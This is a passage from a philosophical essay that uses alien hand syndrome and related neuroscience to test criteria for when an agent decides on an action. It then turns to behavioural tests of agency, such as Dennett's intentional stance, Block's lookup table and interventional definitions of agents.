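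Lhermitte called this utilization behaviour. Like the frontal form of anarchic hand, it follows frontal damage, and objects trigger skilled movements that don't suit the occasion. But these patients weren't surprised by their actions and didn't disown them. When Lhermitte asked why they had acted, they gave answers such as "I thought you wanted me to use them". Pacherie points out that these answers are oddly impersonal. People who invent explanations after other kinds of brain damage usually mention their own wishes, whereas Lhermitte's patients mentioned what the situation seemed to require. When nothing around them prompted action, they tended to be inert and apathetic.

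A patient with an anarchic hand still has plans, can carry them out with the other hand, and tries to stop the anarchic hand when it interferes. Any explanation of the movements therefore has to be consistent with the fact that similar movements bother one group of patients but not another.

### Whether seeing an object triggers the movement

Even in healthy people, seeing an object can slightly prepare the hand that would normally pick it up. When people press a button to say whether a pictured teapot is upright, they respond a little faster with the right hand if the handle is on the right, although the handle's position is irrelevant to the task. Perhaps an anarchic hand grasps things because this preparation has become too strong, or because nothing inhibits it.

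In 1998, Riddoch and colleagues tested a patient whose hands were both affected. They told the patient which hand to use to pick up a cup. If the handle was on the other side, the patient often reached with the hand nearer the handle. The patient made fewer such mistakes when only pointing at the cup or responding to a light. *A direct effect of perception on action when grasping a cup* adds that the effect was weaker when the cup was upside down. It cites this as evidence that the sight of an object doesn't trigger the movement by itself, because what the patient was trying to do made a difference.

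McBride, Sumner and colleagues (2013), in *Exaggerated object affordance and absent automatic inhibition in alien hand syndrome*, measured the effect more precisely. They met four patients with corticobasal syndrome, but three couldn't do the tasks because their movement problems were too severe. The fourth was SA, a 72-year-old woman whose right hand grasped any object that came close to it. She was adamant that she wasn't willing this, and she couldn't stop it by trying.

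SA held a pressure sensor in each hand and looked at pictures of household objects. She had to squeeze with her left hand for kitchen objects and with her right for tools. Each object's handle could point left or right, but its direction was irrelevant to the task. With her right hand, she was 76 milliseconds faster when the handle pointed toward that hand. The average effect was 16 milliseconds in healthy young people and 14 in healthy older people, and SA's was 2.8 standard deviations above the older group's average. The effect was larger in her right hand than in her left even when the researchers compared responses of similar speed, which suggests that it wasn't just a result of her right hand being slow in general, taking over a second to respond.

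A second experiment tested whether something normally suppresses these prepared movements. An arrow appeared for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for SA to identify it reliably, and a jumble of lines then covered it. A clearly visible arrow then showed her which hand to squeeze with. In healthy people, a hidden arrow that points the same way as the visible one speeds up early responses but slows later ones, apparently because the brain has by then suppressed the movement that the hidden arrow prepared. SA's left hand showed this reversal, but her right hand did not. Her right hand also squeezed by mistake on 62 trials, compared with four for her left.

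SA couldn't have been deliberately resisting an arrow she hadn't consciously seen, so the missing suppression seems to be automatic, unlike the conscious effort patients make when they try to let go of an object. This is good evidence about SA's right hand, but weaker evidence about anarchic hands in general. She never had conflicts between her hands, so her results can't explain those. In the experiment with household objects, the wrong hand responded on only 10 of 512 trials, so the researchers mostly measured differences in the speed of movements she had been asked to make, not unwanted grasping. McBride and colleagues also acknowledge that the two effects might be unrelated, and that testing whether they occur together would require a large group of patients.

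Commands, as well as objects, may trigger an alien hand's movements. Pacherie mentions a patient of Kritikos and colleagues who gripped the examiner's fingers with his left hand when asked to, and then couldn't let go despite strenuous efforts. He let go immediately when the examiner ordered him to, so his hand could make the movement even though his own intention hadn't produced it.

### Scanning willed and unwilled movements

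Assal, Schwartz and Vuilleumier (2007), in *Moving with or without will*, studied a man whose left hand sometimes moved by itself after a stroke had damaged his right parietal lobe. They compared his brain activity during these movements with his brain activity when he moved the same hand voluntarily. Voluntary movements activated a wide network, including the right motor and premotor cortex and the left inferior frontal gyrus, which is part of the frontal lobe. When the hand moved by itself, the activity was limited to the primary motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles. This suggests that a movement can start without most of the brain activity that normally organizes a voluntary one.

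Schaefer and colleagues (2010) got a different result with a patient who had corticobasal syndrome, whose unwanted left-hand movements they could trigger in a controlled way. According to *Alien limb syndrome* (2020), motor and premotor areas were active during both voluntary and unwanted movements, but only the unwanted ones also activated the inferior frontal gyrus. The right inferior frontal gyrus helps people stop a movement they have already begun to prepare. McBride and colleagues suggest that its activity might reflect the patient's failed attempts to stop his hand. If so, it would be a response to the unwanted movement and not its cause.

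The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the patients had different diseases and made different movements. *A Critical Review of Alien Limb-Related Phenomena* (2021) notes that the first patient's fingers writhed, while touch set off the second patient's movements. The review discusses only two other imaging studies. One scanned four patients with floating and writhing movements. The other scanned ten patients with corticobasal syndrome at rest, and not all of them had an alien limb. None of this shows what happens in the brain when a hand unbuttons a shirt that its owner is trying to button. A scan can also capture unwanted movements only if they are frequent or easy to provoke, and the complicated movements that interest philosophers are often neither.

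### What the damaged areas have in common

Damage to many parts of the brain can cause alien hand syndrome. Darby, Joutsa and colleagues (2018), in *Lesion network localization of free will*, asked whether these parts belong to one network. They collected 50 published cases in which a stroke had led to movements that the patient denied being responsible for. The damage was in the parietal lobes in 36% of the cases, the inner frontal cortex in 24%, the corpus callosum in 22% and the thalamus in 8%.

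The researchers traced each damaged area onto a standard map of the brain, then used scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest to find other regions whose activity tends to rise and fall with that area's. In 45 of the 50 cases, these regions included the precuneus, on the inner surface of the parietal lobe. The connection was stronger than in 39 cases of hemichorea, in which damage causes involuntary movements on one side of the body but patients still feel that they are the ones moving. Darby and colleagues concluded that the network around the precuneus supports the sense of being responsible for one's actions.

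They also raise a good objection to their own interpretation. A patient with an alien limb who denies responsibility for an involuntary movement is correct. The hemichorea patients, who feel responsible for movements they didn't intend, might be the ones whose sense of agency has gone wrong. The study also relied on descriptions that many doctors had written without a common checklist, and it never measured activity in the patients' own brains.

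A more basic problem has since emerged. The Transmitter's *overdue debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* reports on a critique in *Nature Neuroscience* by Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues, who argue that the mathematics of this method makes it give nearly the same map for any condition. If they are right, the precuneus might have appeared on the map no matter what condition the 50 patients shared. Siddiqi, who has co-authored more than 30 papers that use the method, had similar worries at first but became convinced that the results were real. The comparison with hemichorea is some evidence against the critique, since a map that was exactly the same for every condition couldn't differ between hemichorea and alien hand syndrome. But it would be unwise to rely heavily on the precuneus finding until the dispute is resolved.

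A newer study of corticobasal syndrome seems to support Darby's result. It compared 16 patients who had an alien hand with 25 who didn't, and found that the first group had lost tissue in areas connected to the precuneus. But as Mark describes it, the study also identified those connections using maps of healthy people's brains, so it may not be independent support.

### Lost inhibition

There are three main explanations of what goes wrong, and each works best for different movements. According to the first, objects constantly prompt movements in everyone, and a hand becomes anarchic when the brain fails to suppress them. In Gary Goldberg's version, a system on the inner surface of the frontal lobes produces movements that follow from a person's plans, and a system on the outer surface produces movements in response to what the person perceives. If damage affects the inner system on one side,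 the outer system mostly controls the opposite hand, which then grasps whatever is nearby.

This explains the frontal form well, and SA's results fit it. It also suggests why patients with utilization behaviour don't object. Goldberg thinks they have more extensive damage to the inner system, on both sides, so they may no longer have plans of their own for the movements to interfere with. But lost inhibition doesn't explain an arm that floats upward with nothing to reach for. It is also hard to see what object would prompt a hand to close a book the other hand has just opened, unless the other hand's movement is the prompt.

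### A failed match between predicted and actual movement

The second explanation is mainly about why the movement feels foreign. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also uses a copy of the command to predict what the movement will feel like, which it can then compare with the sensations that follow. On this view, whether a movement feels like one's own depends on whether the two match. The same prediction is supposed to explain why people can't tickle themselves, since the brain dampens sensations it has predicted.

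Pacherie argues that a failed match between predicted and actual movement can't be what distinguishes patients with an anarchic hand. Their hands reach for objects and handle them skilfully, which suggests that the brain's predictions and corrections are working normally. The same is true in utilization behaviour, so if a match were enough to make a movement feel like one's own, both groups should accept what their hands do. A failed match is more plausible in the posterior form, in which damage often affects parietal areas thought to help predict movement, and the patient gets little sensation from the limb.

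Chris Frith and colleagues proposed in 2000 that the mismatch is instead between the movement and what the patient intended. Patients with an anarchic hand still have intentions, so they notice that the hand isn't following them, which explains their frustration. But Pacherie points out that healthy people sometimes catch themselves doing something they didn't intend, such as driving toward work on a day off, and they don't say that their hands have a will of their own. She thinks the difference is that healthy people can stop. Feinberg's group also had a patient whose right hand seemed to do things he was going to want to do, but before he had formed the intention. He still complained about the hand, even though it wasn't acting against his plans.

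Neither version explains why the hand moves, because a mismatch could make a movement feel foreign only after something else had produced it.

### Disconnection between the hemispheres

The third explanation is that damage to the corpus callosum prevents the two halves of the brain from coordinating, so they may start incompatible actions. Each half mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left half can speak, so the patient can explain what the right hand is doing but not what the left hand is doing. This explains why the callosal form usually affects the left hand of right-handed people. It may also explain other odd behaviour, such as that of a patient who, after a stroke in the corpus callosum, nodded while denying that he had seen something on his left.

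Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum to treat severe epilepsy. A recent study found that in patients whose corpus callosum had been cut completely, the two hemispheres' activity at rest was no longer synchronized. But disconnection can't fully explain alien hand syndrome. Mark reports that only five of 157 patients with strokes in the corpus callosum had an alien hand, and that it persisted in only three of 15 patients after surgery. Those three were unusual in being left-handed and having some language in both hemispheres. People born without a corpus callosum almost never have the condition. It also usually appears some time after the damage, so Mark suspects that it results from how the brain reorganizes during recovery.

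Even if the hemispheres act independently, it is puzzling that one so often does the opposite of the other. Both belong to a person who needs to get dressed, and neither has an obvious reason to undress. Mark suggests that the right hemisphere may be reacting impulsively to movements that the left hemisphere starts, rather than weighing the patient's needs. As evidence, he cites patients whose left hand performed an action that the examiner had requested of the right hand, before the right hand could begin. The case reports can't show whether he is right, because a left hand that undoes a button would look the same whether the right hemisphere had compared the options or had only reacted to the other hand.

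## What alien hand syndrome shows about the criterion

*Against Unconscious Volition* (Bayne, 2024) describes a case from Della Sala's work in which a patient knows that a cup of tea is too hot to drink. The patient has two options in mind, drinking the tea now and letting it cool, and thinks it would be better to let it cool, but an anarchic hand lifts the cup to the patient's lips.

### The case against the evaluation-only criterion

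The objection to the evaluation-only criterion runs as follows.

1. The patient represents drinking the tea now and letting it cool as things they could do.
2. The patient evaluates letting it cool as better.
3. The hand lifts the cup, and the patient did not decide to lift it.
4. So a person can meet the evaluation-only criterion while their body makes a purposeful movement that they did not decide on.

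The patient is an agent, who talks, makes plans and can push the cup away with the other hand. So the case doesn't show that the criterion is wrong about who is an agent. But we also want to know which of an agent's movements the agent decided on. We can't use the evaluation-only criterion to find out, because it leaves out what causes the movements.

A movement can match what a person evaluates as best without being one they decided on. Requiring only such a match would exclude lifting the tea, but it wouldn't exclude the movements of Feinberg's patient, whose right hand did things he was about to want to do. If his hand picks up a pen that he would have chosen to pick up a moment later, the movement matches his preferences. But if we take him at his word, he didn't decide on it, because his preferences didn't make the hand move. The causal criterion gives the right result for both patients.

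### The case against the causal criterion

The tea example is also a problem for the causal criterion. The hand finds the cup, grips it and carries it to the mouth. Suppose that some process in the patient's brain represents the tea as good to drink, ranks drinking it above leaving it, and moves the hand because of that ranking. The process might even steady the cup on the way up, so the movement could be as well controlled as any other. An evaluation has then caused the movement, but the patient still didn't decide to drink.

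The two objections concern different evaluations. The patient's judgment that it would be better to wait doesn't move the hand, but another evaluation, which the patient knows nothing about, might. The causal criterion requires an evaluation to cause the action but doesn't specify whose. The second controller on the ledge raised the same problem, though here both controllers would be inside one head.

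Whether any real patient is a counterexample depends on what moves the hand. The sight of the cup might trigger a practised movement without anything evaluating the tea. A part of the brain might evaluate the tea separately from the patient. Or the evaluation might be the patient's own, though the patient doesn't recognize it.

### Whether anything evaluates the tea

Rigato (2019), in *From My Arm Rising to Me Raising It*, classes the movements of an anarchic hand as "zombie-like behavior". She thinks that even the complex ones are like reflexes, purely mechanical responses to some input. If she is right, no evaluation causes these movements, and the causal criterion correctly excludes them.

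The natural test is to change the value of what the hand reaches for, as Adams and Dickinson did with their rats' food. In a similar example from Bayne, a person who reaches for a doughnut despite resolving to avoid sugar will stop on hearing that the doughnut is poisoned, that people who resist will get a million dollars, or that a box of tastier doughnuts is about to arrive. Bayne thinks that none of this would affect an anarchic hand, and that the patient would have to restrain it, for instance by sitting on it. But he says this only to the best of his knowledge and cites no experiment.

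Even if he is right, telling the patient about the poison tests only whether the patient's beliefs affect the hand. A separate process might evaluate the doughnut by its smell and never receive the information about the poison. A better test would change something this process could register. For example, an experimenter could let the patient eat doughnuts until full, then see whether the hand reached for a doughnut less often than for an inedible object that was just as easy to grasp.

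The best evidence that an object merely triggers the hand's movement, though limited, comes from McBride and colleagues' experiments with SA. Her anarchic hand was unusually sensitive to the direction of an object's handle, which affects how easy the object is to grasp but not how worthwhile it is to have.

*Alien limb syndrome* describes how such a trigger might work. Seeing an apple on a table prepares the hand to take it. Normally, whether the person takes it depends partly on their hunger and on who owns the apple. If Goldberg's theory is right, brain damage can remove much of this influence, so the hand takes the apple regardless. On another theory, several possible movements compete, and the prefrontal cortex and other regions bias the competition toward a suitable one. Without that bias, some movement still wins, perhaps the one the object prepared most strongly. This is like the trained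 actor with its critic deleted, which picks the highest-scoring step but doesn't represent that step's outcome as better.

The article itself favours a third theory, on which the brain moves the body by predicting what it will sense and then making the prediction come true. The brain gives more weight to signals with greater precision, meaning signals that vary less. If it predicts that the hand is at position $x_p$ with precision $p$, and the senses place it at $x_s$ with precision $s$, the combined estimate is

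$$\frac{p\,x_p + s\,x_s}{p + s}$$

Suppose the hand rests at 0, the apple is 30 cm away, and the brain predicts that the hand is at the apple. If the prediction and the sensation are equally precise, the brain estimates that the hand is at 15 cm. If the prediction is nine times as precise, the estimate is 27 cm, so the prediction dominates and the body tends to fulfil it. On this theory, an alien limb moves because the brain gives too much precision to predictions about the outcomes of certain actions. This explanation includes no ranking of having the apple above not having it. But the theory also explains ordinary actions without appealing to goals, so it doesn't show that the hand lacks an evaluation that ordinary choices have.

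In the patient studied in *Alien Hand Syndrome*, unwanted movements activated much of the same brain network as voluntary ones. That is more than one would expect from a simple reflex, so "reflex" is probably the wrong word. The finding is compatible with an object triggering a practised routine, because lifting a cup takes some organizing even when the person hasn't decided to lift it.

### Whether a part of the brain decides

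A commentary from CBHD (2010), a Christian bioethics centre, mentions a man whose left hand made a checkers move he didn't want to make. He took the move back with his right hand, and his left hand made it again. Repeating a particular move looks more like a preference than grasping a nearby cup does, but brain damage can also make people repeat the same movement. To tell the difference, one could rearrange the board so that the move would lose a piece, and see whether the hand still made it. One could also block the move and see whether the hand made another with the same advantage.

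Conflicts between the hands are the cases most likely to involve a separate evaluation, because the right half of the brain may have preferences of its own. But the case reports don't rule out Mark's suggestion that the right half only reacts to the other hand.

Suppose part of the brain did compare options, settle on one and guide the hand to carry it out. A functionalist would have little reason to deny that something had decided, but the decision would belong to that part of the brain and not to the patient. Clinicians come close to suggesting this when they write that "the hand" did something. Bayne thinks it is quite problematic to treat hands as agents, and suspects that people really mean what Peacocke called "actions without an agent". That phrase fits a triggered routine much better than a process that weighs its options, which a functionalist would count as a simple agent.

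### Whether the patient decides without knowing it

The CBHD commentary also suggests that patients may have a kind of agnosia, an inability to recognize something despite having the relevant sensations. After damage to the right temporal lobe, some people can hear music but no longer recognize it as music. Similarly, a patient might will a movement without recognizing it as willed.

Some patients' remarks fit this idea. If Feinberg's patient already wanted what his hand was about to get, the wish might have moved his hand before he was aware of it. Mylopoulos, in *A Cognitive Account of Agentive Awareness*, quotes another patient who said "of course I know that I am doing it", but added that it didn't feel that way. This patient may have meant only that the arm was theirs and nobody else was moving it.

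Better evidence would be a hand that reached for things the patient liked and stopped when the patient's wishes changed. Most of the reports suggest the opposite. Anarchic hands have reached for a burning napkin and for the steering wheel of a moving car while the patients tried to stop them. A secret wish to be burned or to crash can't explain these movements if we infer the wish only from what the hand does. Dave's purchase of whole milk is different, because he wants the milk, knows that he wants it, and would leave it on the shelf for a good enough reason.

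A triggered routine is therefore the best explanation of the frontal form. The callosal form is less clear, and little besides a few patients' remarks suggests that an unrecognized evaluation is involved. Perhaps no actual patient is a counterexample to the causal criterion. But a definition of deciding should also be right about cases that could occur, and a part of the brain could evaluate things on its own. The criterion therefore needs an ownership condition, which requires the evaluation that causes the action to belong to the agent as a whole and not only to a part of it.

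### Integration with the agent's other states

Bayne proposes that the representation guiding a movement belongs to the agent only if it is suitably integrated with the agent's intentions, commitments and beliefs. Whatever guides the hand as it lifts the tea fails this test, because the patient's knowledge that the tea is too hot does not affect it.

Hyman's proposal, that a human action results from the integrated working of the cognitive and motor systems, may not exclude the alien hand's movements. When the hand lifts a cup to the person's mouth, their brain has to recognize the cup and direct the arm, so both systems are working together. Hyman adds that the function of this interaction must be to serve the ends of the whole organism, but reaching for a drink normally does that. *On Action and Integration* points out that the proposal includes too much in other cases as well. When someone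 sees a snake, their cognitive, sensory and motor systems together make them afraid and ready to run, but becoming afraid is something that happens to them. The proposal also excludes too much, since a person doing a sum in their head doesn't necessarily use the motor system.

The article's solution is to require integration by the executive system, a set of processes that hold a goal in mind, suppress distractions and unsuitable responses, and activate the abilities a task needs. When someone looks for a robin, for example, these processes keep an image of a robin in working memory, help direct the eyes and screen out noise. The article doesn't discuss anarchic hands, but we can apply its proposal to them. The patient's goal is to let the tea cool, and the processes that should suppress the reach fail to do so. The reach is therefore not the patient's action, although the effort to hold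 the hand down is.

Requiring an action to agree with everything the person believes and wants would be too strict. Bayne describes Pete, who usually drops his son at kindergarten on the way to work. One hot day the kindergarten is closed, so Pete has to take the boy to work with him. Preoccupied, he forgets the boy in the car and walks to his office, and the boy dies. Pete's walk conflicts with his intention to look after his son, but he is still the one who walked, because his knowledge could have affected what he did. If he had remembered that the boy was in the car, he would have gone back. Similarly, someone pacing around a room lost in thought would stop on noticing a venomous snake in the corner. The patient with the tea, by contrast, hasn't forgotten anything, but what the patient knows doesn't stop the hand from lifting the cup.

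This openness to influence comes in degrees, so there will be borderline cases. Rigato places addictive behaviour below the level of action, although she accepts that people can stop it with effort. If they can, their other evaluations have some influence over it, so it seems more accurate to call the behaviour partly their own.

A harder case would be a right hemisphere with its own memories, wishes and plans, all integrated with what the left hand does. The left hemisphere's ability to answer our questions would not be enough to make it the patient, because being able to talk is different from being integrated. If the two halves were about equally well integrated and had little influence on each other, it would be better to say that the body contained two agents for as long as this lasted. Patients with frontal damage don't raise this difficulty, because a routine for grasping cups has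 no plans or memories of its own.

### Bayne on conscious volition

Bayne requires more than integration. He argues that volitions must also be conscious. He uses "volition" for an active mental event that starts and guides behaviour, unlike an intention, which a person can keep while thinking about nothing.

1. A volition belongs to the person as a whole.
2. Anything that belongs to the person as a whole must be able to contribute to "central coordinating agency", which brings it into contact with the person's judgments, intentions and desires.
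3. Only conscious representations can contribute to central coordinating agency.
4. Therefore, there can't be unconscious volitions.

The third premise is the most doubtful. Bayne supports it by comparing volitions with perceptions. Something we perceive unconsciously may speed up or slow down our thinking, but we have to become conscious of it before we can use it in reasoning, and he thinks the same is true of volitions.

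Libet's experiments seem to provide a counterexample to Bayne's claim that volitions are always conscious. A slow build-up of brain activity began about 550 milliseconds before people flexed a wrist, but they reported becoming aware of deciding only about 200 milliseconds before. Mele and the philosopher David Rosenthal think that the volition may have existed before it became conscious. Bayne answers that the early activity may have been only an urge. It may even be a by-product of the method, since researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement, which would make random fluctuations that cross a threshold look like a steady build-up. This answer keeps the experiments from refuting Bayne's claim, but it doesn't establish that the claim is true.

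People who pace or doodle absent-mindedly also seem to be counterexamples. Bayne replies that they are aware of what they are doing, but only in the background. This is hard to check, because a person who can't recall any awareness may have forgotten it or never had it.

Bayne's evidence is also narrower than his conclusion. He wants to show that unconscious volition is impossible in any kind of mind, which he distinguishes from a claim about how particular minds are built, but the evidence about perception concerns human minds. A mind with a different design might coordinate its judgments and desires without being conscious of them. A functionalist can therefore accept the second premise as a version of the ownership condition and treat consciousness as the way people happen to meet it. Consciousness wouldn't be sufficient anyway, because if the patient felt a vivid urge to lift the tea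 and couldn't resist it, lifting the tea still wouldn't be their decision.

### Awareness of acting

People usually know what they are doing without watching themselves do it. Patients with an anarchic hand often lack this awareness of what it is doing. Mylopoulos describes a patient, JC, who was turning the pages of a magazine with his left hand when an examiner touched the fingers of his right hand with a pen. As the examiner moved the pen away, his right hand followed, rising to a foot above the table without JC noticing. One might think that a movement is ours because we are aware of making it.

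On one theory of this awareness, we feel that we did something if it fits the story we tell about ourselves. Pacherie argues that the theory can't fully explain why patients with an anarchic hand reject its movements while patients with utilization behaviour accept similar ones. In her view, patients with an anarchic hand can still form intentions but can't carry them out with that hand, so they feel that their will is powerless. Patients with utilization behaviour can no longer form intentions of their own, so they can't feel that a movement goes against their will.

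Pacherie speculates that an action feels willed because of signals from the system that carries out the intention. She cites experiments on the supplementary motor area, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Electrical stimulation there gave some patients an urge to move, even when no movement followed. In another experiment, magnetic pulses over the primary motor cortex delayed people's movements much more than their awareness of moving. Compared with those pulses, pulses over the supplementary motor area delayed the movements much less and the awareness more. If Pacherie is right, the awareness depends on the intention's control of the movement. That control would then make the movement the person's own, and the awareness would be a sign of the control.

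Mylopoulos separates the two more sharply. She thinks that awareness of acting is a thought such as "I am raising my arm", which forms automatically from the intention that starts and guides the movement. Such intentions nearly always succeed, so people learn to form the thought without waiting to feel their body move. In experiments like Libet's, participants' reported awareness of moving comes, on average, 86 milliseconds before their muscles become active. The thought describes the action, as a belief would, and doesn't help cause it. A patient with an anarchic hand has no intention to lift the tea, so the thought doesn't form.

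Bayne objected to accounts of this kind that a patient might reason that she must be guiding her hand, since nobody else is, and the movement would still not feel like hers. Mylopoulos replies that this belief would come from inference, whereas the thought she has in mind comes from the intention itself. The reply seems right, and it suggests that changing what the patient thinks about the movement would not make it her action, because its cause would be the same.

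Awareness of acting can also occur when there is no action. Some people who are paralysed on one side don't realize it, a condition called anosognosia. When an experimenter asked one such woman to raise both arms, she raised the right one and said she had raised the left one too. And a person can embrace a movement without controlling it. Rigato quotes a man with severe Tourette's syndrome who said "I consist of tics", but many of his tics may have been as involuntary as a sneeze.

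Awareness doesn't seem necessary either. Mylopoulos points out that infants' and animals' lack of alarm at their own movements doesn't show that they are aware of themselves as acting. They may act without this awareness. The ownership condition therefore shouldn't require awareness, though a patient's report that a movement wasn't theirs is still good evidence about what caused it.

### Whether ownership brings the agent back

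The ownership condition may seem circular. The theory is meant to explain what an agent is in terms of evaluations and their effects, but the condition requires those evaluations to belong to the agent. This objection is similar to Velleman's worry that the causal story leaves out the agent, except that here the story includes the agent without explaining what an agent is.

A functionalist can avoid the circle by describing ownership without using the word "agent". An evaluation belongs to the whole system if the system's other evaluations, memories and plans can affect it and what it leads to before the system acts. Hyman compares complex agents to institutions. A university can award a degree although no lecturer, office or exam board can award one alone. We explain this by how these parts work together, and we don't need to add a separate "real university" that does the awarding.

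The executive system could still turn out to be a little person inside the head. *On Action and Integration* replies that the system is a collection of processes, many of them unconscious, and cites Buehler's argument that its capacities differ from those it is meant to explain in the whole human. Keeping an image of a robin in memory, for instance, is much simpler than deciding to look for a robin. This reply works only if the explanation ends in simpler tasks. If we said that the executive system weighs the patient's thirst against the heat of the tea and decides to wait, we would be explaining the patient's decision by another decision.

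Rigato thinks that an action requires the agent to intervene between its mental states and its movements by forming an intention. In her classification of behaviour, a line reading "The agent enters the picture" separates actions from everything below them. She bases the classification on how each kind of behaviour feels, because she assumes that consistent experiences require a consistent explanation. The feeling of being the source of a movement is real and needs explaining. But if Mylopoulos is right, an intention can produce that feeling without the agent adding anything to the causes of the movement, so the feeling isn't evidence that the agent does add something.

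### Deciding without moving

In paralysis, the reverse of the anarchic hand, the person decides but the body doesn't move. Bayne discusses William James's case of a man who tries to raise his arm and believes he has, unaware that something is holding it down. The philosopher Jennifer Hornsby would say that the man acted but that his action lacked its usual effect. Bayne would say that he didn't act, because he thinks acting requires suitable conditions in the world as well as a volition. Both can agree that the man intended to raise his arm.

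Some experimental evidence suggests that people with anosognosia have such intentions. If you try to draw a straight line with one hand and a circle with the other, the line tends to turn into an oval. Garbarini and colleagues asked patients with one paralysed hand to draw the line with their healthy hand and the circle with the paralysed one. In patients who didn't realize they were paralysed, the healthy hand drew an oval, although the paralysed hand never moved. Patients who knew they were paralysed didn't show this effect. Mylopoulos concludes that the first group formed an intention to draw the circle, perhaps because they didn't believe it was impossible. The oval shows at least that something in their brains represented the circle and affected the healthy hand.

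People who know that they can't move may be unable to intend to raise an arm, but they can make other decisions. Suppose a completely paralysed woman compares two treatments and settles on one, but can't tell anyone. She has made a decision, because her evaluations have caused an intention. If a doctor later found a way to communicate with her, she could report the choice she had already made. A patient whose hands, legs and voice had all become anarchic would be in much the same position, except that their body would keep moving. Both would still be agents, because their evaluations would still settle questions and direct what they thought about next.

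The table applies the requirements to these cases and to the nervous climber. The evaluation-only column covers the person's own evaluations, and the causal column any evaluation that produces an intention. The guidance column shows whether that intention controls the movement, and the ownership column shows whose control it is.

| Case | Evaluation-only criterion | Causal criterion | Guidance condition | Ownership condition |
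|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone picks up a drink they want | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| A climber intends to drop his companion, and nerves open his hands | Met | Met | Not met | Met |
| An anarchic hand lifts tea because the cup triggers a routine | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| An anarchic hand lifts tea because a part of the brain evaluates it | Met | Met | Met, if that part steers the hand | Not met |
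| An anarchic hand lifts tea because of the patient's own unrecognized evaluation | Met | Met | Doubtful, since the patient can't stop it | Met, if the patient's other states can affect it |
| A paralysed woman settles on a treatment | Met | Met | No movement to guide | Met |

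## Judging agency from behaviour alone

A completely paralysed woman who settles on a treatment has made a decision, but nobody watching her could know it. She counts as having decided because of what happens inside her, and we can rarely observe what happens inside a system. In practice we treat people, dogs and companies as agents because of what they do. Some philosophers and computer scientists think this is right, because in their view an agent is anything that behaves in a certain way, whatever produces the behaviour.

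### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett held the best-known view of this kind. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics, as we would to a rock on a hill. In the design stance, we assume a thing will do what its maker designed it to do, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. In the intentional stance, we work out what something should believe and want, and expect it to act sensibly given those beliefs and desires. This is the practical way to play against a chess program. We can't trace its calculations, but we can assume it wants to win and will take our queen if we leave it undefended.

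List (2024) reports in *Can AI systems have free will?* that Dennett defined an intentional system as anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". Saying that a rock wants to reach the bottom of the hill doesn't help us predict where it will go, because we can already do that using physics. Dung argues similarly in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that saying a pocket calculator wants to get its sums right adds nothing to our predictions, because it doesn't keep seeking out or maintaining any state. Dung also denies that this makes agency a matter of opinion, since the patterns of behaviour we notice from the intentional stance are real.

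If we see the agent on the ledge take a single step, "it wants the fruit" predicts no better than "it always goes right". To distinguish the two, we have to move the fruit around. The agent with the jammed motor then keeps going right, and the intentional stance fails. But suppose an engineer extends the stored table to cover ten kinds of object, any of which may be on either side. Each of the table's 100 entries sends the agent toward whichever object the original agent would have valued more. An observer can predict all hundred steps of either agent from a single ranking of the ten objects. The intentional stance therefore works equally well for both, although only the original agent ranks the objects.

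### Block's lookup table

In his 1981 article "Psychologism and Behaviorism", Ned Block used a much larger table of this kind to argue against behavioural accounts of intelligence. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as this one has, and prints the next line. Its replies are as sensible as the programmers' own, but it only searches a list, and Block concluded that it has no intelligence. If he is right, two systems could respond identically to everything even though only one of them is intelligent. The same argument applies to agency, since a machine could store actions in the same way.

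Dennett could answer that no such machine can exist. If a person has 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn and speaks thirty times, the conversation can go in $1000^{30} = 10^{90}$ ways, but the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Anything that converses well must therefore produce its replies in some other way. This argument is a good defence of the intentional stance as a practical test, but a weaker one of it as a definition, which should also be right about machines that nobody can build. The argument also doesn't help in the ledge case, where the table needs only a hundred entries.

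He could also say that the intelligence belongs to the programmers, who thought of every reply in advance. This seems true, and it fits the earlier verdict on the engineer who weighed the fruit against the cliff before writing "right" in the table. But this answer depends on where the responses came from, and the intentional stance was supposed to make it unnecessary to ask that.

The most consistent answer would be to accept that the machine is an intentional system. "Agent" would then describe a pattern in behaviour, and the difference between comparing options and looking up a step would be a difference in engineering. But we could no longer say that the original agent decides and the agent with the table doesn't.

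### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more demanding test. It starts from Dennett's idea that reasons move agents, and defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as any agent could, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximize profit would probably change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

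Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It can go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30. Now the experimenter changes $q$ to 0.1 and lets the mouse find out over repeated trials. The two chances are reversed, so a mouse that wants cheese will start going left.

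Further interventions can identify the mouse's goal without examining its brain. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse equally likely to get cheese wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, this suggests that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. The goal identified this way is an event in the world, getting the cheese, rather than a state of the mouse that represents cheese as good.

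We can run the same kind of test on the ledge by swapping the fruit and the cliff, letting the system adapt, and seeing whether it now steps left. If the system can see the fruit, though, the hundred-entry table will also send the agent left, even though the table hasn't changed. So suppose that fog hides both sides and that we put the agent back on the ledge after every fall.

Suppose an agent has learned a value of +10 for stepping right and −100 for stepping left, and corrects a value by half the error after each step. The first time it steps right after the swap, it falls, and the value of stepping right drops to −45. A second fall lowers it to −72.5. The agent still goes right, because further falls only bring that value closer to the −100 it assigns to stepping left. But if it sometimes tries the other side at random, a single piece of fruit raises the value of stepping left to −45,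 and from then on it prefers left and so passes the test.

### What passes and what fails

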